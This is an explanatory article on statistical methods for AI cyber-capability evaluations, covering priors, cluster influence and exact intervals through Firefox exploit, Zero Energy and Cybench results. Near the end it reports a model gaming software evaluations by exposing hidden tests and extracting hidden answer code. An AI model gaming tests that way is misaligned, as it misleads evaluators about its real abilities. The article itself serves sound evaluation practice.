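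In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rate was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of its overall performance lies midway between these, even though most of the questions were about reasoning. An evaluator could get much the same estimate by averaging the two domain scores, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that this wouldn't give a reliable standard error.

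They also say that the framework is robust with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. That is plausible when each group has few trials, but having few groups is a different problem. With the variances from the eight-target example, a simple form of partial pooling would estimate the result for a target with two trials by giving 87% weight to its own result and 13% to the overall average. With 25 trials, the target's own result would get 99%. Partial pooling would therefore barely change the eight estimates, and it can't show how a ninth target would behave.

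One of their rules for comparing models is risky with few targets. If one model's credible interval lies inside the other's, they treat the models as performing equally well. When data are scarce, one interval can easily contain another because it is very wide.

### More information, or more assumptions?

Supporters of hierarchical Bayesian models argue that simpler methods waste information. A t interval doesn't use the fact that a success rate lies between 0% and 100%, and averaging each target's trials first discards the number of trials behind each average. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on tests of AI agents and found hierarchical Bayesian models the most stable. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap.

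A stable estimate isn't necessarily right, because a strong prior keeps an estimate nearly the same whatever the data are. Evidence for the models has to come from testing them against known answers, including in cases where their assumptions are false.

NIST fairly describes mixed models as gaining precision by making more assumptions. The models also offer some ways to test those assumptions. With hundreds of questions, for instance, an evaluator can check whether the estimated difficulties look normally distributed. The assumptions matter most when there are few targets, and are also hardest to check then. With eight targets, a test of normality would miss all but the most extreme departures.

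*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats software package, uses only frequentist methods. But it acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies and produce statements closer to what people already think a confidence interval means. Such statements help readers of safety reports, who mostly want to know how likely it is that a rate exceeds some threshold. However, that probability is only as reliable as the prior and model used to calculate it.

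Luettgau and colleagues defend priors against the charge of subjectivity by noting that a stated prior is open to criticism. They recommend mildly informative priors and a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they are plausible. The advice is sensible, but some of the priors in their own examples were tight. For the spread between domains on the logit scale, they used the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two domains with scores of 47% and 84% are 1.8 apart on that scale. Because each domain had thousands of questions, the prior did little to distort the separate scores. It could distort a claim about untested domains much more, because only two domains were available to correct it.

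### Showing how much the prior matters

Five targets provide very little information about how much targets differ in difficulty. If difficulties are normal on the logit scale, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, even with unlimited trials on each target. With eight targets, the range is 0.7 to 2.0. A Bayesian estimate of the standard deviation therefore depends heavily on the prior.

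The table shows how this affects a result. It assumes that the five targets' logits average to the logit of 30%, that chance variation within each target is negligible, and that the evaluator knows the standard deviation of the difficulties.

| Standard deviation between targets (logit scale) | Range containing 95% of targets | 95% interval for the median target, from five targets |
|---|---|---|
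| 0.1 | 26% to 34% | 28% to 32% |
| 1 | 6% to 75% | 15% to 51% |
| 3 | 0.1% to 99% | 3% to 86% |

The eight rates in the running example have a standard deviation of about 3 on this scale, after adding half a success and half a failure to each target so that 0% and 100% have finite logits. A prior centred on values around 0.1 would pull the estimated standard deviation far below 3 and make the interval much too narrow.

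An evaluator can show readers how much the prior matters by taking a few steps:

- Before fitting the model, state in plain success rates what the prior implies, as the middle column does. Anyone who has run a cyber evaluation can see that "nearly all flaws have success rates between 26% and 34%" is implausible.
- Fit the model with at least three priors for the spread, including one that allows targets to range from almost impossible to almost certain, and print all the intervals side by side.
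- Show the prior and posterior for the spread together. If they look almost the same, the data have contributed little.
- Replace the assumed distribution as well, for example by using a normal distribution of logits instead of a beta distribution.

If the intervals from different reasonable priors agree, the evaluator can report one of them with some confidence. If one prior gives 28% to 32% and another gives 3% to 86%, the evaluation hasn't measured the general success rate, and reporting only the narrower interval would hide that.

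### Listing the targets instead

With only a handful of targets, it is often better to give no interval for flaws in general, because a valid interval can be so wide that a reader learns nothing from it beyond the number of targets. With five targets whose rates had the same standard deviation as in the example, a t interval would extend 53 points to either side of the average. With three targets it would extend 106 points, so it would cover every possible rate wherever the average fell.

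All of these methods also treat the targets as random draws from some population, but few evaluators who build five elaborate test networks can say what that population is.

The evaluator can instead list every target with its own count and interval. Trials on a single target are close to independent if the evaluator resets the target each time, so simple methods work again. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for independent trials because it stays between 0% and 100% and has good coverage even with little data. For the targets with both successes and failures, it gives:

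| Target | Successes in 25 trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 80% to 99% |
| 3 | 6 | 11% to 43% |
| 4 | 3 | 4% to 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% to 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 1% to 20% |

Targets 1, 7 and 8, where every trial had the same outcome, need a one-sided limit. Together, the intervals show that the model succeeds reliably on some flaws and almost never on others.

People who decide whether to release a model have to generalize from the results, even if the evaluator gives no interval. Without one, they may take the 30% at face value or generalize from whichever target they remember best. This is a serious objection to leaving out the interval, and a reason to explain the omission in words. Showing the result for each target also helps, because a decision-maker who sees one flaw at 96% and another at 4% is less likely to assume that the next one will be near 30% than someone who sees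 only an average.

Eight targets are a borderline case. If the evaluator can name the population and the targets weren't chosen for being easy or hard, an interval of 2% to 67% is worth printing beside the list, because it indicates that the average success rate is unlikely to be negligible or close to 100%. With five targets or fewer, the evaluator should usually print only the list.

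## How much of a result comes from one or two targets?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox 147 browser's JavaScript engine in 250 trials, a success rate of 72.4%. When Anthropic reran the test without two of the flaws, the reported rate fell to 4.4%. Evaluators can check whether a result depends on a few targets by measuring influence, which is how much the result changes when one observation or cluster is removed.

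### Two flaws behind 181 exploits

Anthropic gave the model a collection of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the engine. The crashes fell into 50 categories, and Anthropic ran five trials for each. Anthropic told the model which category to start from, but the model could use any crash in the collection and had to work out which ones were useful. A trial scored 1 if the model ran its own code and copied a secret (a full exploit), 0.5 if it gained partial control, and 0 if it made no progress. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and Firefox 148 fixed the flaws.

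Besides the 181 full exploits, Anthropic counted 29 trials with partial control. Nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes those flaws caused. The system card gives the results only as charts, so the values below come from two online summaries of the card, *Section 3* and *Firefox 147*. Their figures for Mythos Preview's first run match Anthropic's counts.

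| Model | Full exploit, all crashes | Full exploit, without the two flaws | At least partial control, all crashes | At least partial control, without the two flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

For Mythos Preview, the answer depends on what counts as a success. The two flaws account for almost all of its full exploits, but it gained at least partial control about as often without them as with them. Removing them lowered its average score from 0.78 to 0.45, a change that is harder to interpret than either rate. An evaluator therefore has to measure separately how much one or two targets affect each figure in the report.

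The two flaws also affect which of the older models looks more capable. Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control more often than Sonnet 4.6 in the original test but less often in the second test.

### Starting points and flaws

An evaluator who follows the usual advice might cluster the 250 trials by starting category, since Anthropic assigned five trials to each. The standard error of the 72.4% would be about 2.8 percentage points if the category made no difference, and 6.4 points if all five trials in a category always had the same outcome. Even the larger standard error gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 85%, which doesn't show that the result depends on two flaws.

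The cluster-robust formula assumes that different clusters are independent. The clusters here were the starting categories, and they weren't independent, because trials from different categories converged on the same two flaws.

The intraclass correlation could make this problem worse. If the model finds the same two flaws wherever it starts, success rates will be similar across categories. The estimated correlation within categories will then be close to 0 and the design effect close to 1, so the 250 trials will look like 250 independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent is reasonable for predicting what the model would do from another starting point in the same collection of crashes, but badly wrong for predicting what it would do with a different collection.

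It is better to cluster trials by the flaws available to the model than by the flaw it used, because a failed trial has no such flaw and the evaluator learns the grouping only from the outcomes. In the Firefox test, every trial gave the model the whole collection of flaws, so there is only one cluster for a claim about other browsers or other sets of flaws. The data therefore can't provide a standard error for such a claim, as with ExploitBench and its single engine.

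A smaller overlap can also matter. Suppose the evaluator in the eight-target example finds that targets 1 and 2 contain the same faulty library, and that the model used it to break into both. The two targets now belong in one cluster, which leaves seven clusters. The success rate is still 30%, but the cluster-robust standard error rises from 15.1 to 20.0 points, and the t interval extends 49 points to either side.

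Some benchmarks check whether the model used the flaw it was assigned. Anthropic explains that in ExploitGym, models sometimes gain control through a different flaw, so an AI judge reads each successful attempt and counts it only if it used the intended one. Each counted success is therefore clustered under the flaw it actually used. But the judge is the same model being evaluated, so any misunderstanding it has about a flaw could affect both the attack and the verdict.

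Success rates can differ greatly depending on whether an evaluation counts only the assigned flaw or any flaw. On CyberGym, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 reproduced the assigned flaw in 83.8% of tasks but caused some crash in 99.4%. In about one task in six, it crashed the software without reproducing the assigned flaw. An evaluator may want to count those crashes when assessing what an attacker could do, but should leave them out when estimating success on particular flaws.

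### The same test on later models

Anthropic kept using the Firefox test as its models improved. The table combines figures from its system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Full exploits in 250 trials | Share | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Mythos Preview, repeated run | 177 | 70.8% | 86.8% |
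| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% | At least 98.0% |

None of these four cards' sections on Firefox reports a run without the two flaws, so the rise from 177 to 245 could mean that Mythos 5.1 exploits the same two flaws more reliably, that it can exploit many more flaws, or both. A model that could reliably exploit only one of the two could score 250 out of 250. The result without the two flaws was 4.4% in April, and by September an update to that figure would have been more informative than the total.

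The wording can also mislead. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 say that Mythos Preview produced a full exploit for 70.8% of "targets". This means 177 of 250 trials, not a share of the 50 starting categories, since 70.8% of 50 is 35.4. In most of those 177 trials, the model probably exploited the same two flaws.

### Leaving out one target at a time

The simplest influence diagnostic is to remove each target in turn and recalculate the result. In the eight-target example, this gives:

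| Target left out | Success rate on the other seven | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | −10.0 |
| 2 | 20.6% | −9.4 |
| 3 | 30.9% | +0.9 |
| 4 | 32.6% | +2.6 |
| 5 or 6 | 33.7% | +3.7 |
| 7 or 8 | 34.3% | +4.3 |

Leaving out both target 1 and target 2 gives 11 successes in 150 trials, or 7.3%.

To see how much a result depends on one target, the evaluator has to remove all of that target's trials together. Removing a single successful trial against target 1 lowers the rate by only about a third of a percentage point, because the other 24 successes on that target remain. Someone who removed each of the 200 trials in turn would conclude that nothing in the data had much influence.

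The range from 20% to 34% is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, but it is much narrower than one. It shows how much the result depends on any single target, and says nothing directly about targets the evaluator didn't test. The cluster jackknife turns the same eight recalculated rates into a standard error:

SE = √((G − 1)/G × sum of squared changes)

G is the number of targets. The squared changes add up to about 261, and √(7/8 × 261) gives the same 15.1 points as before. Targets 1 and 2, which produced most of the successes, contribute 72% of the sum and so account for most of the uncertainty too.

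A reader can sometimes put limits on a target's influence without seeing the results for each one. For example, Anthropic ran nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, and reported an average success rate of 33.7% for Opus 5, equivalent to about 3.03 fully solved challenges. Removing any one challenge would leave an average between 25% (2.03 out of 8, if the model always solved it) and 38% (3.03 out of 8, if it never did). If the model always solved two of the challenges, removing both would lower the average to 15%.

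It also helps to measure how concentrated the successes are. The statistician Edward Simpson published an index of concentration in 1949, and ecologists adopted it to describe how evenly a community's animals or plants are spread over species. An evaluator can square each target's share of the successes, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Successes spread evenly over six targets would give 6. In the eight-target example, the model succeeded at least once on six targets, but the result is 2.9. The calculation uses only successes, so it also works when the evaluator knows which flaw each successful run used but can't assign the failures to flaws.

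An evaluator can remove several items at once. Anthropic did this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, which it uses to watch for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results for its error bars. The spread shows how sensitive the index is to the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic considered the index's greatest source of uncertainty. But any two random selections of 80% share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average, the spread is only half the standard error, so these error bars are probably too narrow for a claim about other benchmarks that Anthropic might have used.

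### Leverage, Cook's distance and DFBETAS

Targets 1 and 7 have the same number of trials, yet removing target 1 moves the success rate more than twice as far. Statisticians explain this by separating leverage from influence. Leverage is a cluster's potential to affect the result, and it depends on the design of the study, not on the outcomes. For a success rate over all trials, a target's leverage is its share of the trials. Write L for that share, r for the target's own success rate and p for the overall rate. Removing the target changes the overall rate by:

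−L/(1 − L) × (r − p)

Each target in the example has a leverage L of 1/8, so L/(1 − L) is 1/7. Target 1 is 70 points above the overall rate, so removing it lowers the rate by 70/7, or 10 points. Target 7 is 30 points below the overall rate, so removing it raises the rate by 4.3 points.

If the evaluator runs another 100 trials on target 1 and all succeed, the target's leverage rises to 42%. Removing target 1 lowers the merged rate by 33 points, from 53% to 20%. The evaluator could have foreseen before seeing any results that one target could shift the rate this much, because leverage depends only on how many trials each target gets.

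In *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) extended these measures from single observations to whole clusters. Their Stata package, summclust, calculates them along with two versions of the jackknife standard error. One version measures the spread of the recalculated results around the original estimate, and the other measures it around their own average. With 25 trials on every target, the two are equal. With the 100 extra trials on target 1, they are 32.9 and 32.6 points, well above the 23.5 from the ordinary cluster-robust formula. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend checking leverage to find data for which cluster-robust methods are likely to work poorly.

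Their package also reports partial leverage, which is a cluster's leverage over one quantity in a larger analysis. Suppose an evaluator runs the same number of trials on each of the eight targets, gives the model hints on two of them, and compares its success rates with and without hints. Each target with hints has a partial leverage of 37.5% over the difference, while each of the other six has about 4%. The estimated effect of the hints therefore depends mainly on the two targets that have them.

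Whether a change of 10 points is large depends on how precise the study is. Cook's distance, which the statistician Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, takes this into account. For the average of the targets' success rates, it is the squared change from removing a target, divided by the squared standard error. It is (10.0/15.1)², or 0.44, for target 1, 0.39 for target 2, and at most 0.08 for each of the others. Common rules of thumb call a case influential if its distance is above 1, or above 4 divided by the number of cases (here 4/8, or 0.5). By either rule, none of the eight targets is influential.

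A related measure, DFBETAS, divides the change by a standard error that uses only the variation among the remaining targets. Its formula for an average is:

DFBETAS = (average with the target − average without it) / (s/√G)

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates on the remaining targets. Removing target 1 lowers s, so the change is larger relative to s. DFBETAS is 0.82 for target 1 and 0.74 for target 2. Both are just above the usual cutoff of 2/√G, or 0.71.

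These measures barely register the two targets with 49 of the 60 successes because of a problem called masking. When the evaluator removes either target, the other keeps the average high and the standard error large. Once target 1 is gone, removing target 2 lowers the rate from 20% to 7.3%. Cook's distance for target 2 is then 0.94, and its DFBETAS is 3.6, nearly five times the new cutoff.

With only eight targets, fixed cutoffs are not much use. The evaluator can instead print the rates recalculated after removing each target, and should also do this for each pair of targets, since there are only 28 pairs.

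### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

An evaluator can find the smallest number of targets whose removal would reverse a conclusion, instead of measuring how far each target moves the result. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager developed this idea in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from prominent economics studies, even when the standard errors were small.

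In the eight-target example, the evaluator can find the smallest set by trying every combination of targets:

| Conclusion | Fewest targets whose removal reverses it | Success rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is above 25% | 1 (target 1 or 2) | 20% or 21% |
| The rate is above 10% | 2 (targets 1 and 2) | 7% |
| The rate is above 5% | 3 (targets 1, 2 and 3) | 4% |
| The rate is below 35% | 2 (targets 7 and 8) | 40% |
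| The rate is below 50% | 4 (targets 5 to 8) | 58% |

The lower two rows matter as much as the others in a safety report. A claim that a model's success rate is below a danger threshold may depend on a couple of targets where the model never succeeded, and the claim fails if those targets turn out to be broken.

Trying every combination is impossible with larger data sets, because there are more than 10²³ ways to remove ten observations from a thousand. Broderick, Giordano and Meager therefore use an approximation. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies it to measurements of gene activity in cells.

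1. Give every observation a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the result would change if that weight were reduced slightly.
2. Use this to predict the effect of reducing the weight all the way to 0, which removes the observation.
3. Sort the observations by their predicted effects, starting with those that push hardest against the conclusion.
4. Add up the effects until their total is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The observations added so far are the estimated smallest set.

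The analyst can then repeat the analysis without those observations. If the conclusion reverses, the weakness is real, whether or not a smaller set would also reverse it. If the conclusion holds, the approximation may still have missed a set that would reverse it.

The gene-activity paper notes that the approximation works best when the removed set is a small part of the data, and two targets out of eight are not a small part. The method predicts that removing target 1 will lower the rate by 8.75 points and removing target 2 will lower it by 8.25, which would leave a rate of 13%. The actual rate after removing both is 7.3%. Because every other target is below the average, the method would also predict that removing any of them could only raise the rate. An evaluator who trusted it would wrongly conclude that no set of removals could bring the rate below 10%.

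Finding a small set of targets whose removal changes a conclusion doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong, because this approach looks for the worst case. If two targets were lost at random from the example, they would be targets 1 and 2 only once in 28 times. A result close to a threshold will always be easy to push across it.

But *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* gives good reasons to care about small sets. Real samples often lack a few people whom researchers couldn't find or who refused to answer, and these people may not be typical. Researchers also want to apply their results to populations that differ somewhat from the one they studied. Evaluators have the same problems. A team that can't get two of its planned targets to run may well lose the most complicated ones. The flaws that attackers find next year will also be a different mix from this year's eight.

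The result again looks much more robust when the unit is the trial than when it is the target. An evaluator removing single trials would have to delete 45 successes, or 22.5% of the data, to bring the success rate below 10%. Removing just two targets would also bring it below 10%, and the evaluator could easily have picked two different ones.

### A distortion, or the dangerous finding itself?

When two of eight targets supply 82% of the successes, a statistician may suspect that they distort the average, while a security expert may think they are the whole point of the evaluation.

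An influential target may have a scoring error, leave its secret somewhere easy to find, or resemble a published example that the model saw in training. Anthropic corrected its earlier scores on Cybench, an established set of hacking puzzles, after discovering that some successful answers had been marked wrong. A target may also work perfectly but represent very few real systems, in which case 30% is a poor prediction of how the model would do elsewhere.

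In the Firefox test, there is strong evidence that Mythos Preview's success with the two flaws was a real finding. The flaws came from a widely used browser, and every model had access to them. Opus 4.6 had discovered the crashes itself but produced only two full exploits in 250 trials, and Sonnet 4.6 produced none or almost none, so the flaws were not so easy that any capable model could exploit them. Mythos Preview could pick them out of a large collection from almost any starting point and usually turn them into a full exploit, which is the skill an attacker needs when choosing among flaws.

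Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview used four different flaws to reach full control, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and unreliably. Four is a modest number for a collection with 50 crash categories. The 72.4% is good evidence that the model could exploit this engine when given these crashes, but it is not evidence that the model could exploit 72% of Firefox flaws. The second test suggests that the share it could exploit was far lower.

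The two readings answer different questions. One exploitable flaw may be enough to show that a model can do serious damage to a particular program, and averaging it with 49 harmless ones would hide the danger. The average matters for predicting performance on other flaws, but an estimate that depends on two flaws is weak. That weakness is a reason to doubt the percentage, but a developer shouldn't use it to dismiss the danger, since the two exploits still work.

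An evaluator can look for evidence about which interpretation fits by reading several successful attempts on each influential target, checking how earlier models did on it, and asking someone who knows the software how common such flaws are. If other targets of the same type are easy to find, testing a few of them is better still.

### Why deletion is only a diagnostic

It would be a mistake for an evaluator to remove targets 1 and 2 after finding that they are influential and then report 7%, because the evaluator would have chosen what to remove by looking at the results. The 7% is the success rate on the targets where the model did badly.

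This kind of selection lowers the reported rate even when no target is unusual. Suppose all eight targets were equally hard, with a true success rate of 30%. Some would still look easier by chance, and an evaluator who always removed the two with the most successes would report between 26% and 27% on average. In a dangerous capability evaluation, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

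Removing a target is reasonable if it has a fault unrelated to the model's score, such as a program that doesn't start or a secret that is visible in the instructions. The evaluator should look equally hard for faults in targets where the model failed. If the evaluator rechecks only surprising successes, corrections can only lower the success rate. A broken scoring program on target 7 would matter as much as a leaked answer on target 1, and would be much easier to overlook. The report should still give the success rate with and without any removed target.

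A trimmed mean is a poor replacement for the ordinary average. It leaves out the highest and lowest success rates and averages the rest, which gives 23% in the eight-target example. It therefore always discards the target where the model succeeded most often, which may be the one that matters most. Some statisticians would still prefer a method like this, which automatically limits the influence of extreme values. The rule is also symmetrical, and the evaluator can choose it in advance.

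### Deleting rows or running the test again

Anthropic took the two flaws' crashes out of the collection and ran the Firefox test again, rather than deleting trials from its existing results. The new run shows what the model does when part of the test is missing, while deleting trials would have shown how much the calculated result depends on part of the data.

In the eight-target example, recalculating the result without target 1 should give almost the same answer as rerunning the evaluation without it. The model attacks one target at a time, so removing target 1 doesn't change what it does to the others. A new run on the other seven targets would differ from the 20% only by chance, so it wouldn't be worth the cost.

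In the Firefox test, deleting trials from the results can't replace a new run. Even if all ten trials from two starting categories had been full exploits, deleting them would lower the success rate only from 72.4% to 71.3%, because trials from the other 48 categories used the same flaws. An evaluator who left out one category at a time would therefore have found no influential clusters.

The evaluator could instead delete the trials in which the model used the two flaws. If all 181 full exploits used them, 69 trials would remain, and the model gained partial control in 29 of those (42%). In the new run, it gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials. The deleted trials can't show what the model would have done without the two flaws, because it had no need to try anything else while they were available.

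Sonnet 4.6 is an even clearer case, because removing flaws seems to have helped it. It gained at least partial control in 4.4% of trials with the full collection and 12.0% without the two flaws. After inspecting a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 recognized the two flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the other crashes more thoroughly when they were gone. Deleting rows from the original results couldn't reveal this, because the outcomes of the remaining trials would stay the same.

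Part of the improvement may have been luck or a change in the test setup. In a later run with the full collection, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 gained partial control in 8.8% of trials, twice the original rate. If the trials are independent, the difference between 8.8% and 12.0% could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Evaluators who compare an original test with a reduced one should therefore repeat both, preferably at the same time and with the same software.

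A new run is worthwhile when the model can choose what to attack, or when its success in one place affects what it does elsewhere. For example, in a simulated corporate network, the model might enter through the same badly protected computer in every trial. Deleting those trials would leave nothing to analyse, but fixing that computer and running the test again would show whether the model can find another way in.

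## What do unbroken runs of failure or success show?

In the eight-target example, the model succeeded in all 25 trials on target 1 and in none on targets 7 and 8. The usual formula gives each of these results a standard error of zero, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. The cluster-robust formula also gives zero if every trial in an evaluation has the same outcome. Taken literally, a standard error of zero would let an evaluator conclude from one failed attempt that the model will never succeed.

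### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The exact binomial interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934, contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. It doesn't use a standard error. If the true rate were at the lower end of a 95% interval, the model would do at least as well as it did only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were at the upper end, the model would do as badly as it did or worse only 2.5% of the time. For target 3, with 6 successes in 25 trials, the interval is 9% to 45%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval of 11% to 43%.

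With no successes, the calculation fits on one line. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The rate can't be below zero, so evaluators often give only an upper limit, which is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 25 failures on target 7, the upper limit is 11.3%, so the model might still succeed about once in nine attempts. An unbroken run of successes gives a lower limit instead. For the 25 successes on target 1, it is 0.05^(1/25), or 88.7%.

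The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, but the approximation is much too high for short runs.

| Failures in a row | Exact upper limit (one-sided 95%) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Over 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The Wilson method is less reliable for these runs. Its one-sided limit for 25 failures is 9.8%, but a model with a true rate of 10% would fail 25 times in a row 7% of the time, so the limit would be too low more often than the promised 5%. The exact limit is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. (A Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate equally likely gives a similar limit, 10.9%.)

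### No successes in 250 trials

Suppose an evaluator picks five other flaws, the model attacks each one 50 times, and every attempt fails. If each attempt counts as a trial, the result is 0 successes in 250, with an upper limit of 1.2% on the success rate.

That limit is correct for the model's average success rate on these five flaws, even if some are harder than others. For any given average, 250 failures in a row are most likely when all five rates are equal, so differences between the flaws can only make the limit more conservative.

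For a claim about flaws of this kind, the sample is five targets, and the model solved none of them. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such flaws it can solve is 45%. If the model could solve 45% of them, a random sample of five would contain no solvable flaw 5% of the time (0.55^5). If it could solve 10%, that would happen 59% of the time.

Here, a flaw is "solvable" if the model would succeed at least once in 50 attempts. A model with a 1% success rate on a flaw would fail all 50 attempts 61% of the time, so a longer test might find more solvable flaws. The 45% is also the upper limit on the model's average success rate against such flaws, which it would reach if it always succeeded on 45% of them and never on the rest.

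If 1,000 attempts on each flaw all failed, the limit for these five would fall to 0.06%, but the limit for flaws in general would stay at 45%. Only testing more flaws would lower the general limit. It would fall below 10% after 29 randomly drawn flaws without a success, below 5% after 59, and below 1% after 299.

### Zero Energy: one network, solved every time

AISI published an unbroken run of successes on 1 December 2026. Its Zero Energy test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier networks for models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and no planted route. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

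OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the network. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports the counts, times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Exact 95% interval for this network | Median time | Median cost |
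|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |

These intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail. A one-sided lower limit for 12 out of 12 is 78%. Either way, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably succeed in most further attempts on the same network from the same starting point.

Zero Energy gives AISI only one target from which to generalise to other networks. Even if AISI had drawn it at random from all corporate networks, the model's success would only put a lower limit of 5% on the share that it can solve. AISI didn't draw it at random, so any conclusion about other networks has to rest on what Zero Energy was like. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. As with ExploitBench and V8, success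 against strong defences suggests that the model can beat many weaker ones, but doesn't give a success rate for them. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems, real users or anyone watching for intruders.

### The same head start in every run

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI also misconfigured the test, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

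This error affected every run alike, so no number of reruns would average it out. If AISI repeated the test until GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it 1,200 times out of 1,200, the exact interval would narrow to 99.7% to 100%, but it would still apply only to a model that starts with internal access. The success rate from outside the network could be anything from 0% to 100%, and readers could not detect the error from the interval.

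A fault in a single run matters much less than one present in every run. An unrelated infrastructure failure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, and AISI's count of 11 out of 11 leaves that run out. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%. Readers can do this calculation if the evaluator reports the interrupted run. They can't do a similar calculation for the misconfiguration, because AISI has no runs without it.

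Despite the mistake, the 12 successes are still good evidence about an attacker who already has access to the network, perhaps through a stolen laptop. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold inside it. Comparing the results will measure the effect of the extra access, which more runs of the original test could not do.

### Cybench: 35 targets and a ceiling

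More targets don't help if they are all too easy. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions, and Anthropic used 35 of them to test Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved each of the 35 in all ten trials.

Success in all 350 trials gives a one-sided lower limit of 99.1% on the model's success rate per trial. Those trials cover 35 puzzles, and solving all 35 every time gives a lower limit of 92% on the share of similar puzzles that the model would solve ten times out of ten. Counting puzzles instead of trials hardly weakens the result, because there are enough puzzles.

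Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the most capable models. Mythos Preview and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 100%, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish them. Yet Mythos Preview did far better on the Firefox test, and it reproduced the assigned flaw in 83% of CyberGym tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

Benchmarks on which models score close to the maximum can also mislead people who compare models from different companies. Epoch AI, a research group, gives this as one reason for the confusion over whether Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models already scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two.

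The interval for a saturated benchmark is narrow because the model's scores have almost no room to vary. It measures precisely how well the model does on puzzles of this difficulty, but does not show how much harder a puzzle would have to be before the model failed. Zero Energy has the same limitation for the two Astra models, even though it was new and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. Both models solved it in every completed run, so their results differ only in time and cost.

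### Proving a capability and ruling it out

One success proves a capability under the test conditions, so AISI would have known that GPT-6.2 Astra could break Zero Energy even if the other 11 runs had failed.

However, a success proves a capability only if the model did not cheat. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model packed code into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Such a success shows some skill at exploiting the test, but not the skill the test was meant to measure. Evaluators can usually deal with this by reading the successful run closely, since one genuine success is enough to prove the capability.

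Failures need checking too, because an evaluator who wrongly marks the only success in 250 trials as a failure will report an unbroken run of failures and miss the proof that the model can do the task. Anthropic once wrongly marked some correct Cybench answers as failures.

Failures, even when scored correctly, rule out much less than a success proves, because they apply only to the targets tried and to the time, computing budget and instructions that the model had. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompting. Better tools can also help, as they did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

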